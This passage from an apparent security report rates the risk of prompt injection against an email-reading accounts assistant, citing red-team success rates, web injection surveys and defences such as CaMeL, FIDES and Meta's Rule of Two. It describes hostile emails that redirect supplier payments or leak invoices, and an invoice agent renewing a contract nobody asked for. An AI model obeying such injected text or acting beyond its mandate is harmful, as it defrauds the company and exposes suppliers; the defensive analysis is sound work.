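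The car standard's example scale is a little better here. Breier and Hou (2026) explain in *Automotive Hardware Attacks* that the analyst adds up points for difficulty, and that some factors can add more points than others. 14 points are enough to lower an attack's feasibility from High to Medium. Preparation time is the only factor that can do this alone, since an attack that takes more than a month to prepare gets at least 17 points. But the scale has no factor for user interaction, so it couldn't account for the clerk's phone call.

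Assessors who add up points can still disagree. Breier and Hou cite complaints from the car industry that the scale gives inconsistent results, partly because analysts interpret "window of opportunity" very differently. Their own example is an attack that uses an electromagnetic pulse to disrupt a car computer's check on its software. This attack can get any of the four feasibility ratings, depending on the attacker's access to the car and on whether someone has published the method.

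They propose two rules that would work well for agents. One is to rate an attack as carried out by someone copying a known method, not by the person who invented it. Text is very easy to copy, so if somebody spent months finding an email that got past Gemini's defences and then published it, the next attacker would need minutes, at least until Google blocked it. The other is to give no credit for resistance until there is evidence of it. For the accounts assistant, that evidence would be records of the clerk's calls, not just a policy requiring them.

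With that evidence, the company could cap the likelihood at Unlikely when one step would stop nearly every attempt, whatever the mean. Case A with a reliable phone check would then be Medium instead of High. The cap shouldn't apply to every 0, because phishing also scores 0 for user interaction and people often fall for it.

*MATRA* (2026), a risk method with a case study on the OpenClaw agent, keeps such barriers visible in a different way. The assessor rates how well an attack suits the attacker's abilities and, separately, its chance of succeeding against the defences, then combines the two ratings.

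### Easy attacks and probable attacks

All six factors measure how easy an attack is, not whether anyone wants to carry it out. Stealing a stranger's emails and switching on their lights are both rated Very Likely, though it is hard to see who would profit from the second. The study calls this score "Likelihood/Practicality", but the car standard's term, "feasibility", is more accurate. A Very Likely rating doesn't mean that the company should expect the attack this year, because predicting that would take evidence about how often people try and how often they succeed.

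OWASP's methodology includes the attackers' motive and the size of the group that could attack. Case A would score high on both, since the reward is money and anyone on the internet can write to the mailbox. A company can add these factors to the TARA list, but it should be careful with OWASP's factor for skill. OWASP gives a higher score when the attackers are more skilled, while Nassi and colleagues give a higher score when the attack needs less skill. Either scale makes sense on its own, but the two would partly cancel each other out if a list included both.

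The company also can't use the factors to rate case D, in which the assistant misreads an honest email, because there is no attacker to assess. *MATRA* recommends assessing accidents as rigorously as attacks when an agent can act on its own. For case D, the company could instead count how often the assistant changes the wrong record.

### What the worst score hides

Taking the worst of the four impact scores makes sense because an average would let three negligible scores lower the rating of a threat to someone's life. But once one score is critical, the other three can't raise the overall impact score any further.

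In the Gemini study, Nassi and colleagues rate the impact of stealing one user's emails as critical. They give the same impact and risk ratings to releasing a worm that steals emails from everyone it reaches. Their scales describe harm to a single user, so they don't account for the number of victims. Nassi and colleagues point out that an attacker can reach more people just by sending more invitations, but this doesn't affect any score.

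The accounts assistant has the same problem in case B. Sending one supplier's invoices to an outsider would get the same privacy score as sending every supplier's. By contrast, OWASP's privacy factor has separate scores for one person, hundreds, thousands and millions of people.

### Resetting the scales for a company

The study's money thresholds suit a private person, for whom losing $10,000 could be a disaster, but it wouldn't be one for most companies. According to CU Times' *New FBI Report Shows Internet Crimes Continued to Soar in 2025* (2026), Americans made more than a million complaints of internet crime in 2025 and lost nearly $21 billion, or roughly $20,000 per complaint. A few very large frauds pull that average up, but a scale whose top level starts at half the average can't distinguish a loss a company can absorb from one that would bankrupt it. Business email compromise, the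 category closest to case A, cost $3 billion that year, according to IC3, the FBI's internet crime centre.

OWASP ties financial damage to annual profit, and a company can do the same. Suppose the company with the accounts assistant makes $400,000 a year and has several hundred suppliers. Its directors might agree on these levels:

| Level | Loss as a share of annual profit | Loss for this company | Suppliers whose records leak |
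|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Under 0.1% | Under $400 | None |
| Minor | Under 1% | Under $4,000 | One |
| Moderate | Under 5% | Under $20,000 | 2 to 10 |
| Severe | Under 25% | Under $100,000 | 11 to 100 |
| Critical | 25% or more | $100,000 or more | More than 100 |

Settling the percentages before anyone rates a finding matters more than their exact values, because otherwise a team can adjust the scale until it gets the rating it wants.

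On this scale, an $8,000 loss is moderate, and the risk in case A falls from Very High to High. For a firm that made only $20,000 a year, the same loss would be critical, and the risk would be rated Critical. It is better to rate the total loss up to the likely moment of discovery than the loss from a single payment. If the company pays this supplier $8,000 every month and the supplier complains only after three months, the loss is $24,000, which is severe, and the risk is Very High again.

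Finally, OWASP recommends comparing the model's ratings with those of a team of experts and adjusting the scores until they match. The company could test its scale on a few past frauds and breakdowns whose seriousness everyone agrees on. The scale needs adjusting if it rates an afternoon of lost work as more serious than a stolen payment.

Until the directors agree on a scale, the register can show the rating on the study's scale and list the choices that would change the rating.

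| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Likelihood | Very Likely, mean 2.5. Equipment 3, expertise 2, window of opportunity 3, knowledge 2, elapsed time 2, user interaction 3 |
| Impact | Severe: financial loss of $8,000 |
| Risk (TARA, study's scales) | Very High |
| Alternative readings | High if the clerk's request counts as standard interaction. On the company's own money scale, High for one $8,000 payment and Very High for three |

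## Rating a threat with little history

Case A's rating of Very Likely describes how easy the attack is. The company also wants to know how often to expect it. It could estimate the frequency of an older threat, such as burglary, by counting past cases, but goal hijacking is an emerging threat with too little incident history for that. The assessor has to use substitutes, mainly expert opinion, counts of attempts and test results, none of which directly measures the chance that this company will lose money this year.

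### Why past cases are a poor guide

Few hijackings come to light. If case A happened, the company would probably report an ordinary payment fraud, because the only visible sign would be a payment to the wrong account. The case could be counted as a hijacking only if somebody found the email and matched it to the assistant's log.

The company's own clean record is weak evidence too. Suppose the assistant has run for six months without a successful attack. If successful attacks came at random and averaged six a year, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none in six months. The clean record rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about six a year. Six thefts of $8,000 each would cost this company 12% of its annual profit.

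The systems also change within months. Microsoft has fixed EchoLeak and Google has added defences to Gemini, so a count of last year's successful attacks partly describes versions no longer in use. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, warns that indirect injection isn't a problem a company can solve once. Attackers adapt to each new defence, and every new tool or source of text gives them something else to try.

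### Expert votes and 6,639 incidents

For the 2026 edition of its Top 10 for language-model applications, OWASP (2026) tested its experts' opinions against real incidents, using a method that ReversingLabs describes. The project collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI, and classifiers sorted the 6,639 that had enough detail. A vote among practitioners counts for three-quarters of the final ranking and the incidents for one-quarter. The project's leaders wanted the data to be able to move an entry by a tier where it clearly disagreed with the vote, but they didn't want one noisy year of data to override the judgement of hundreds of specialists.

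Practitioners voted prompt injection the top risk, but it would have dropped out of the top ten on incident counts alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP attributes this to teams defending heavily against injection, so that fewer successful attacks reach a public database. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) quotes OWASP's term for this, the "defense effect". Misinformation, by contrast, ranked near the bottom of the vote and near the top of the incident record.

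The defence effect is plausible, but the counts can't confirm it. They would also be low if few attackers had tried, or if victims hadn't noticed. Some hijackings may be counted under another heading, since a classifier could reasonably label a hijacked agent that leaks invoices as disclosure of sensitive information. Entries in vulnerability databases also often record flaws that researchers found rather than attacks by criminals.

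Even perfect records of this kind wouldn't give a frequency, because nobody knows how many applications the incidents came from. The ranking is a good reason for the company to take prompt injection seriously, but the company can't tell from it whether to expect one attack a year or one every ten years. The misinformation result may be more useful for case D, in which the assistant misreads an honest email, because wrong answers that lead to wrong actions seem to be more common than practitioners assumed.

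### Injection attempts in the wild

Another substitute is to count the attacker's attempts, whether or not they work. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 archive of the public web, using 3,963 phrases typical of injections. They checked the matches and found 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. Two other sources, which scan for internet-connected machines, brought the total to 15,387.

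Very few of these injections were attempts at theft. The largest group, 8,469, was meant to make a model produce garbage, such as strings of random numbers. Another 4,093 were meant to stop AI systems from reusing a site's content or personal information, and 3,096 were meant to expose automated visitors. Only 13 were meant to extract data, and nine of those targeted only the system prompt. The study has no category for diverting a payment.

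Google scanned several monthly versions of the same archive and found that malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It published no absolute numbers, so the increase could be from 100 pages to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. Most of what it found looked like pranks or experiments by individual site owners. However, Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the security firm Forcepoint saw the same templates on several domains and suspected organised tooling.

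There is less evidence from email. Microsoft (2026) reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days. It found 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, meant to plant something in an assistant's memory, usually an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. All came from real businesses promoting themselves, and each required the user to click a link.

These counts do not show that payment fraud through agents is rare. The web studies looked for known phrases, such as an order to ignore previous instructions, but the email in case A can read like routine correspondence. It also goes to a private mailbox, which no web archive includes. Someone who wants to steal from an accounts department has little reason to put the attack on a public web page.

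The company may learn more from its own mailbox, where staff could count the fraudulent requests to change bank details that arrived over the past two years. Most were presumably aimed at people rather than AI agents, but the senders already know the address and want the same thing as the attacker in case A. The number of senders is therefore a reasonable starting point for estimating how many people might try to redirect the agent.

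### What test results measure

Tests can show how often an attack works once somebody tries it. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in a test that achieve the attacker's aim. The rate depends heavily on how hard the attacker worked, how many tries each attack got and what defences were in place.

The clearest demonstration, now almost two years old, is NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025. It describes tests of an agent running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in simulated workplaces. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Specialists from the US and UK governments then used some of the tasks to develop new attacks for this model, and the best of these succeeded 81% of the time on tasks they had held back.

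Khodayari and colleagues ran a newer but less demanding test. They took 100 of the injections from their search and asked 13 models to summarise the pages containing them, presenting each page in four formats.

| Test | Target | Attacker's effort | Tries | Defences | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khodayari and colleagues, 2026 | 13 models summarising web pages | None aimed at these models | One for each injection, model and format | The models' own resistance | 1.6% overall |
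| NIST, 2025 | Agent on Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Strongest existing attack | One | The model's own resistance; no others described | 11% |
| NIST, 2025 | Same agent | Specialists wrote attacks for this model | One | As above | 81% |
| NIST, 2025 | Same agent, five harmful tasks | Not specified | One, then 25 | As above | 57%, then 80% |

The 1.6% and 81% figures come from different models, tasks and dates, so the gap between them doesn't measure progress. The 2026 test used whatever text website owners had written, and the models had no tools to misuse.

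When the researchers stripped a page down to plain text, 3.9% of the injections worked, compared with 1.1% when the model received the page's full code. The code contains clues that a sentence is hidden from human readers, and plain text removes them. Injections worked most often against small models reading plain text, at 8.0%. If the accounts assistant's program strips the formatting from emails before the model reads them, the company should test the assistant with the formatting stripped.

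In six runs, the model pointed out the injected instruction and followed it anyway. A test that counts warnings as successful defences would miss these failures.

AI developers often report results like these in a system card, a document that accompanies a new model. A figure for the exact model behind the assistant is a better starting point than one for another model, because models differ in how easily they are hijacked. CAISI found that DeepSeek's models were easier to hijack than leading US ones. But the assessor should check that the card states the attackers' effort, the number of tries and the defences. Without those details, an agent with a reported hijacking rate of 11% could be one that better attacks would hijack 80% of the time.

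An average success rate can also hide a high rate for the task that matters. NIST's five tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing a user's largest files and demanding a ransom, and attacks succeeded far more often on some tasks than on others. The company needs the success rate for changing bank details, even if the assistant resists nearly all other attacks.

### Where an attack stops

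A single success rate doesn't show how far the failed attacks got. Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues (2025) address this in *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* by studying AI-Q, an NVIDIA assistant that researches a topic and writes a report. They used probes to inject attacks into the workflow and evaluate their effects as they spread. Their released data cover 2,596 security test runs without defences and 2,600 with them. Each record contains the intermediate inputs, outputs and tool calls, so an analyst can follow hostile text through the system instead of checking only the final report.

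The accounts assistant could have the same kind of test. These figures are invented:

| Stage | Runs that get this far | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| The model reads the hostile email | 300 | |
| Its plan includes changing the bank details | 60 | 20% |
| It requests the change | 15 | 25% |
| The program makes the change | 15 | 100% |
| The clerk approves the next payment | 12 | 80% |

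The attack succeeds in 12 of 300 runs, or 4%. The program stops nothing, so all the protection comes from the model and, to a small extent, the clerk. A better-written email could raise the first two percentages in the table together. An assessor who saw only the 4% might think the assistant had several working safeguards.

Multiplying the percentages gives the right total because each one is a share of only the runs that passed the previous stage. Percentages from separate tests may not combine this way. For example, emails that get past the model could be unusually convincing, and so more likely to get past the next check.

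### From a test result to a likelihood

Suppose each attempt has a chance *p* of success, and the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the others. The chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

An assistant that resists 99 out of 100 attacks would probably still be redirected at least once in 200 independent attempts, since the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%.

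An attack that fails every test may still have a success rate above zero. If an attack works 1% of the time, a tester needs about 300 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it succeed at least once. So if all 300 tries fail, the success rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. When every test fails, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests.

A company could run 300 tests without a successful attack, and 200 attempts could still have an 87% chance of hijacking its assistant. To be 95% confident that 200 attempts had less than a 5% chance of success, it would need to run about 11,700 tests, all without a successful attack. That is feasible for a software company with automated tests, but probably not for an accounts department.

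Real attempts aren't independent, though, so assuming independence can overstate or understate the risk. A 1% average success rate could mean that every email works one time in a hundred, or that one email in a hundred always works and the others never do. In the second case, an attacker who picked one email at random and sent it 200 times would have a 1% chance of success, not 87%. An attacker who sent 200 different emails would still have about an 87% chance.

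NIST's repeated attacks show the same effect. The average success rate for one attempt was 57%. If every attempt independently had that chance, an attacker would almost certainly succeed within 25 tries. The measured figure was 80%, presumably because some of the five tasks rarely worked however often the testers tried.

An attacker can also learn between attempts. The accounts assistant answers its mail, so a stranger can see which wording gets a useful reply and adjust the next email. This raises the chance of a successful attack above the formula's result. But somebody may notice the first dozen strange messages and block the sender, which lowers the chance.

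Tests with a fixed set of attacks have a different weakness, because the developer may already have seen those attacks and trained the model against them. The 1% limit from 300 clean tests applies only to emails like those in the test, and to the version of the assistant that received them. Repeating the tests doesn't extend the limit to new kinds of email. In NIST's evaluation, a company relying on the fixed set would have expected attacks to succeed 11% of the time, but new attacks succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three simulated workplaces, so the attackers didn't need detailed knowledge of each one.

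### An expected loss for case A

Expected loss is the average amount a company would lose per year if the same year happened many times. For case A, it is the number of attackers who try in a year, multiplied by each attacker's chance of changing the record, the chance that the company pays before it notices, and the amount it then loses.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers per year | 0.1 | 1 | 4 |
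| Chance that an attacker changes the record | 5% | 20% | 80% |
| Chance that the company pays before noticing | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| Loss if it pays | $8,000 | $8,000 | $24,000 |
| Successful frauds per year | 0.0025 | 0.15 | 2.9 |
| **Expected loss per year** | **$20** | **$1,200** | **$69,000** |

The chances in the second row are loosely based on the test results. An attacker who sent three copied emails, each with the 1.6% chance from the web study, would succeed about 5% of the time. Sending twenty varied emails, each with a 1% chance, would raise that to nearly 20%. The high figure assumes an attacker as capable as NIST's specialists and an assistant no more resistant than the agent they tested. Everything else in the table is a judgement, including the $24,000, which assumes three monthly payments before the supplier complains.

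The high estimate is about 3,500 times the low one. This range overstates the uncertainty, because the four inputs are unlikely to all be at their lowest or all at their highest. Narrowing it would take better evidence, especially about the number of attackers and their chance of success. In the table, these vary by factors of 40 and 16, while the other two inputs vary much less. Testing the assistant could narrow the chance of success but not the number of attackers, which is another reason to count the fraudulent requests in the mailbox.

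The company can also decide without settling on one number. Suppose phoning suppliers about new account numbers would cost $200 a year in staff time and stop nearly every such fraud. With the middle values for the other inputs, each attacker costs the company $1,200 on average, so the calls pay for themselves if at least one attacker tries every six years. The directors only have to decide whether that seems likely, which is much easier than choosing between 0.1 and 4.

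Expected loss treats a 15% chance of losing $8,000 as equal to a certain loss of $1,200. That is reasonable for a company with a profit of $400,000. A firm that couldn't pay its staff after losing $8,000 should give more weight to the loss in a bad year than to the average loss.

### Should an unproven attack count as likely?

One view is that an assessor should rate an attack as likely once researchers have shown that it works, even if nobody has reported a criminal using it. The AIVSS threat multiplier comes close to this position, since it reduces the uplift for such an attack by only 3%.

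The main argument for caution is that an attack, once written, takes almost no effort to copy. In the web study, 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections. Microsoft traced the promotional prompts it found to free, ready-made tools, and concluded that using the technique is now as easy as installing a plugin. A company that waits for the first criminal case before acting may have little time to prepare for the next one.

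However, if every threat gets a high likelihood rating, the ratings don't help rank them. In the Gemini study, for example, the order depended almost entirely on impact. A security team with money for two fixes can't use likelihood to choose from 14 threats that are all rated Very Likely. Staff may also start to ignore the ratings, which would be worse than a few of them being slightly wrong.

Some evidence also suggests that attackers don't always use methods that are easy to copy. Google looked for the data-theft prompts that researchers had published in 2025 and found no significant use of them on the web by February 2026, perhaps because criminals had easier ways to steal. Google reasonably expects use to grow, because agents are becoming more valuable targets and attackers are using AI to lower their costs.

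The argument for caution and the objection are both right, the first about how fast an attack can spread and the second about what a rating is for. An assessor can accept both by treating a demonstrated attack as feasible and then asking who would gain from using it on this agent. In Case A, a stranger could gain $8,000 through a mailbox that anyone can write to, so a high rating is reasonable before the first known incident. An email that traps the assistant in an endless task is just as easy to copy, but few people would profit from it, so it can rank lower until there is some sign that somebody wants to use it.

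### Recording confidence and changing the rating

Two threats can both be rated High even if one rating comes from months of testing and the other from an afternoon's discussion. The register should therefore record confidence separately from the rating.

| Confidence | Evidence behind the likelihood rating |
|---|---|
| High | Tests on the current version of the agent, by people who adapted their attacks to it, or real attempts in its logs |
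| Medium | Tests on the current version with fixed attacks, or adapted attacks on a very similar agent |
| Low | Judgement, or evidence from other systems or an earlier version |

When confidence in a rating is low, assessors should prioritize testing the threat rather than raise its rating. They should start with the threats that have the highest impact. If they moved every doubtful threat up a level, most emerging threats would end up at the top, and nobody could tell which were there because of evidence.

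The company should also agree in advance how new evidence will change the rating, since people tend to find reasons to keep a rating they have already defended.

| New evidence | Response |
|---|---|
| The logs show that an outsider hijacked the agent | Raise the likelihood to Very Likely that day |
| Someone publishes an attack on the same model or a similar agent | Try it within a week, and raise the rating if it works |
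| The agent gets a new model, tool or source of text | Lower confidence to Low until somebody repeats the tests |
| Testers who adapted their attacks have no success | Lower the likelihood by one level at most |
| Industry incident counts disagree sharply with the rating | Move the likelihood by one level at most |
| Several months pass without an incident | Change nothing, unless the logs show real attempts that failed |

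The rule makes it easier to raise a rating than to lower it, because one success proves that an attack is possible, while repeated failures can't prove it impossible. The one-level limit on industry counts follows OWASP's reasoning about noisy data. But ratings shouldn't only ever rise, so a company that pays for good tests should be able to use the results to lower them.

The severity scores for case A are based on the assumption that the hostile email works in most runs, but nobody has tested this on the company's assistant. Confidence in the likelihood is therefore Low, even though the rating is Very Likely.

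| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Expected loss | $20 to $69,000 a year, with a middle estimate of $1,200 |
| Confidence in likelihood | Low: the evidence comes from other agents and from judgement |
| Confidence in impact | Medium: the company knows the size of the invoice but not how many payments would go out before discovery |
| Evidence to collect next | Fraudulent requests to change bank details in the past two years; 300 tests with varied emails, recorded stage by stage |
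| Rating expires | When the model, tools or sources of text change, or after six months |

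## Choosing mitigations and accepting the remaining risk

Case A's register entry does not yet list a treatment or a residual risk, the risk left once mitigations are in place. A mitigation can make the model less likely to follow hostile text, limit what a hijacked agent can do, or help people notice and undo the damage. For the accounts assistant, limits on what the agent can do deserve the most attention because they work even when the model follows hostile text.

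### Making the model harder to fool

Developers can train a model to rank instructions by source, run a classifier over incoming text, or mark untrusted content. A company can add most of these defences to an existing agent without removing any of its abilities.

The choice of model greatly affects how often known attacks succeed. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran the same 949 test cases on agents built on five models. With no other defence, the attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1 and never against GPT-5.5. They warn that the zero may reflect the attacks used in the test more than the model's resistance. In tests, attackers who adjust to the defence have eventually defeated most filters and trained defences, according to *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) and *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language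 Models* (2026). A company should therefore use these defences to make successful attacks rarer, but still plan for one to succeed.

### Limiting what a hijacked agent can do

The most direct way to limit a hijacked agent is to remove rights that it doesn't need.

OWASP's term "least agency" means giving an agent no more freedom to act than its task requires, which limits both its rights and what it can decide without asking. In an example from OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), an invoice agent notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that its work can continue. The vendor and the amount are both within its limits, but nobody asked it to commit the company to a contract.

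OpenAI also advises companies to put each control as close as possible to the effect it limits. In case A, the best place is the supplier database, which could reject any change to bank details that comes from the assistant's account.

Limits on outgoing data work against case B, in which the assistant sends invoice records to an outsider. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes labels that record who may read each piece of data. Anything the agent derives from two sources may go only to people who can read both. Suppose an invoice record is open to the company and one supplier, and a stranger's email is open to the company and the stranger. A reply based on both has the label

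{company, supplier} ∩ {company, stranger} = {company}

so the program won't send it to the stranger without a person's approval. It also won't send it to the supplier, even if the supplier asked an honest question and the assistant merely read the stranger's email in the same session. The program should therefore handle each email separately.

### CaMeL on case A

CaMeL, a design that Google DeepMind published in 2025, separates planning a task from reading untrusted content. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain its parts. If the accounts assistant used it, the clerk's request to deal with the morning's mail would go like this:

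1. A planning model receives the clerk's request and the descriptions of the tools, but none of the emails.
2. It writes a short program: fetch the messages, pick out questions about invoices, look up each invoice, reply with the due date, and leave everything else for the clerk.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. When it needs something from an email, such as an invoice number, it passes the email to a quarantined model that has no tools and can only return a value.
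4. The interpreter tags every value with its source and with who may read it. Anything derived from an email keeps the email's tag.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against the company's policies and allows or refuses the call.

The hostile email reaches only the quarantined model. It may cause that model to return the wrong invoice number, but it can't add a step to the program, which has no step for changing bank details. The protection CaMeL claims is that untrusted content can't introduce actions that weren't already in the plan.

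The protection is weaker if the plan contains the action. The assistant's job includes keeping records current, so the planning model might reasonably write a branch that updates the record when a supplier reports a new account. The hostile email then only has to look like such a report. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, call this branch steering. Case A then depends on step 5, where the company needs a policy that bans entering any account number from an email into a supplier's record. That policy would also block honest suppliers' changes, so a person would have to handle those changes.

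### What CaMeL costs and leaves exposed

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL in teams where one agent hands work to others. The average attack success rate across the five models fell from 12.9% to 0.2%. They set no security policies, so the improvement came only from committing to a plan in advance. On a separate set of 112 industrial tasks, CaMeL lowered the share completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Most of the failures happened because CaMeL committed to a plan before seeing the data.

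*SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival design, reports a greater loss of usefulness. None of 629 attacks succeeded against its adapted version of CaMeL, but that version completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw. The adaptation may account for some of the gap. CaMeL also uses more computing. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that, on the median task, CaMeL needed about 2.8 times as much input text and 2.7 times as much output text as an undefended agent. Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen, and these agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models.

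This design handles requests like "Deal with the mail" poorly, because the right action depends on what the emails contain. The company should expect the agent to be unable to complete some tasks, though probably fewer with a newer model.

If the plan has the quarantined model summarise emails, a hostile email can still make the summary false, as in case C. The tags can also be wrong. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) shows that when an email's content determines which branch the program takes, a value can depend on the email without getting its tag.

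A larger gap appears when agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a team of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and planted a hostile instruction in a database of job applicants. They then asked the team to send a colleague a summary of the applicants. The lead agent never read the instruction as a command, but it pasted the summary into its request to the agent that sends messages. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. The accounts assistant would have the same weakness if the company split it into a mail agent and a records agent and let one write free text to the other.

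### Successors and deployments in 2026

Peters-Gill and colleagues closed this gap with multi-CaMeL, in which agents pass instructions and data to each other separately. No attack in their test succeeded against it, and the two strongest models completed almost as many tasks with it as with ordinary CaMeL.

CaMeLoT checks the plan before anything runs. It maps every path the program could take and looks for one that breaks a rule, such as changing bank details before somebody has approved the change. If it finds one, it returns that path to the planning model, which can then repair the plan. This avoids discovering the problem halfway through a task.

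Other successors try to recover the lost tasks. *Twin Agent* (2026) reports almost no successful attacks and slightly better task performance than an undefended agent. *APPA* (2026) gives an agent ways to continue after the system blocks an action, and attributes much of its task performance to this recovery. Its tests leave out AgentDojo, the benchmark behind much of the evidence for CaMeL, because leading models now resist that benchmark's standard attacks without an added defence. A low attack success rate on AgentDojo is therefore now weak evidence that a defence works.

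The clearest deployed example is FIDES, a related design that Microsoft added to its Agent Framework as an experimental feature. GitHub's Copilot CLI, a coding agent, also has experimental support for it. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) explains that FIDES labels content as trusted or untrusted when the agent reads it, without needing a complete plan beforehand. Each tool has a rule for what it accepts. In case A, opening the email would make the session untrusted, and the tool that changes supplier records would then be blocked or need a person's approval.

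FIDES has two limits that matter here. Once untrusted text enters a session, the rest of the session usually counts as untrusted, so the assistant couldn't read its mail and then make an unrelated change the clerk had asked for. FIDES also treats the output of any unlabelled tool as trusted. If the developers labelled the mailbox but forgot the saved notes and invoice records, a stranger's sentence could come back through either as trusted text, as in paths 4 and 5.

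### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a design rule that a company can apply without new software. Until somebody can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy inputs
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- **C:** it can change things or communicate with the outside world

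An agent that needs all three properties should run only with human approval or another reliable check. The rule draws on Willison's lethal trifecta, but property C includes changing records as well as sending data out, so the rule covers case A.

The accounts assistant has all three properties. To remove A, the company could let it read only emails from known suppliers, which would stop strangers but not a dishonest supplier or someone who has broken into a supplier's mailbox. Removing B would cut it off from the supplier and invoice records, without which it could hardly do its job. Removing C is the most practical choice. The assistant would read the mail and draft replies and changes, and a person would approve them before they took effect. In case A, the new account number would need that approval.

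Meta claims that this rule blocks the most serious consequences of an injection. Meta doesn't report how many tasks an agent can no longer complete under the rule, so nobody can compare that loss directly with CaMeL's. For the accounts assistant, the main drawback would be the extra time it takes the clerk.

Meta says the rule does not protect against several problems, including agents' own mistakes, as in case D, and false information in a response, as in case C. The word "session" is also a problem, because the assistant's notes can bring a stranger's words into a session that never opens the mailbox. The company would therefore have to count the notes as untrustworthy input.

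Splitting the work between agents can also defeat the rule. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) describes a team in which an agent follows the rule on its own, but the team breaks it because text moves between agents. The paper suggests tracing where untrusted text and private data can travel. If both can reach an agent that can change something, the team breaks the rule. In the corrected team, ordinary software extracts a few fields from what a sender wrote, and no model reads the rest.

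### Why approval fails

Both designs leave some decisions to a person. Microsoft argues that routine approval scales poorly and makes people less vigilant, and Meta notes that its rule can fail when a user blindly confirms a warning. For example, a clerk who approves harmless changes every day may approve a fraudulent one out of habit.

Even an attentive clerk can approve a bad change if the request is misleading. If the assistant writes an explanation for each change, the hostile email can shape it, and the clerk then relies on the attacker's description. OpenAI recommends showing reviewers the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination. For case A, the program should build the request directly from the tool call and show the supplier's name, the old and new account numbers and the email that the new number came from.

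Even with a perfect display, the clerk can't tell by looking at an account number whether it belongs to the supplier. Checking that requires information the attacker doesn't control, so a phone call to the supplier is more useful than another confirmation button.

Asking for approval less often also helps. With labels, a program can allow harmless actions automatically and ask a person only when untrusted text or private data is involved. An assistant that reads strangers' emails all day could still need approval often, so the company should require it only for the few changes that could cost the company money or expose its records.

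### Noticing and undoing the damage

Detection is a reasonable second line of defence for case A, because weeks may pass between the change to the record and the payment. The database could keep the old account number, alert somebody whenever a number changes, and hold the first payment to a new account for a few days. Any of these could save the $8,000. Detection is a poor second line of defence for case B, because nobody can recall the records once the email has been sent.

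OpenAI points out that stopping an agent and revoking its access are separate jobs. A stopped agent's credentials may still work, as in the Cline attack, and revoking them doesn't stop work already under way. Staff should practise both jobs before they need them.

### What SHIELD and the government guidance add

Narajala and Narayan's *Securing Agentic AI* sets out six mitigation strategies, together called SHIELD, and connects each one to the threats in their ATFAA framework.

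| Strategy | What it could mean for the accounts assistant |
|---|---|
| Segmentation | Separate accounts for reading mail, changing records and sending email |
| Heuristic monitoring | An alert when the assistant behaves unusually, such as editing bank details while answering a question about a due date |
| Integrity verification | Cryptographic checks that nobody has tampered with the program or the saved notes |
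| Escalation control | Extra rights for one approved action, which then expire |
| Logging immutability | A log that neither the assistant nor the clerk can edit |
| Decentralized oversight | Approval of important changes by more than one person or system |

The last two are the most useful additions, because CaMeL and the Rule of Two do nothing about the dishonest clerk in path 7. A second approver could stop the clerk's change, and a log that the clerk can't edit would show who asked for it. Integrity verification is less useful, because in path 4 the assistant itself saves the false note, so a check for tampering would find the note unchanged.

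Narajala and Narayan acknowledge that monitoring needs careful tuning to avoid false alarms, that tamper-proof logs can be expensive and that frequent checks annoy users. They mention least agency only as a subject for future research.

In their May 2026 guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise that designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need human approval. They should sort actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. By that test, the agent could still change a delivery address automatically but would need approval to change a bank account. An organisation should give an agent little access at first, expand it gradually and remove access after failures. The agencies also suggest asking whether a repetitive task needs an agent at all. A web form where suppliers log in to update their details might replace the riskiest part of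 the accounts assistant's job.

### Two packages for the accounts assistant

Suppose the company is choosing between two packages. The filter package leaves the assistant's rights alone:

- a model with a better record against injection
- a classifier for incoming emails, and markers around their text
- the clerk's approval of each change to bank details, based on the assistant's explanation

The limits package assumes that an email will sometimes fool the model:

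- The supplier database refuses the assistant's changes to bank details, phone numbers and email addresses.
- An employee who doesn't approve payments enters new bank details, after phoning the supplier on the number already on file.
- The assistant can email only addresses on file, in reply to a message from that address, and can include only that supplier's records.
- The program copies sums straight from the invoice records into summaries.
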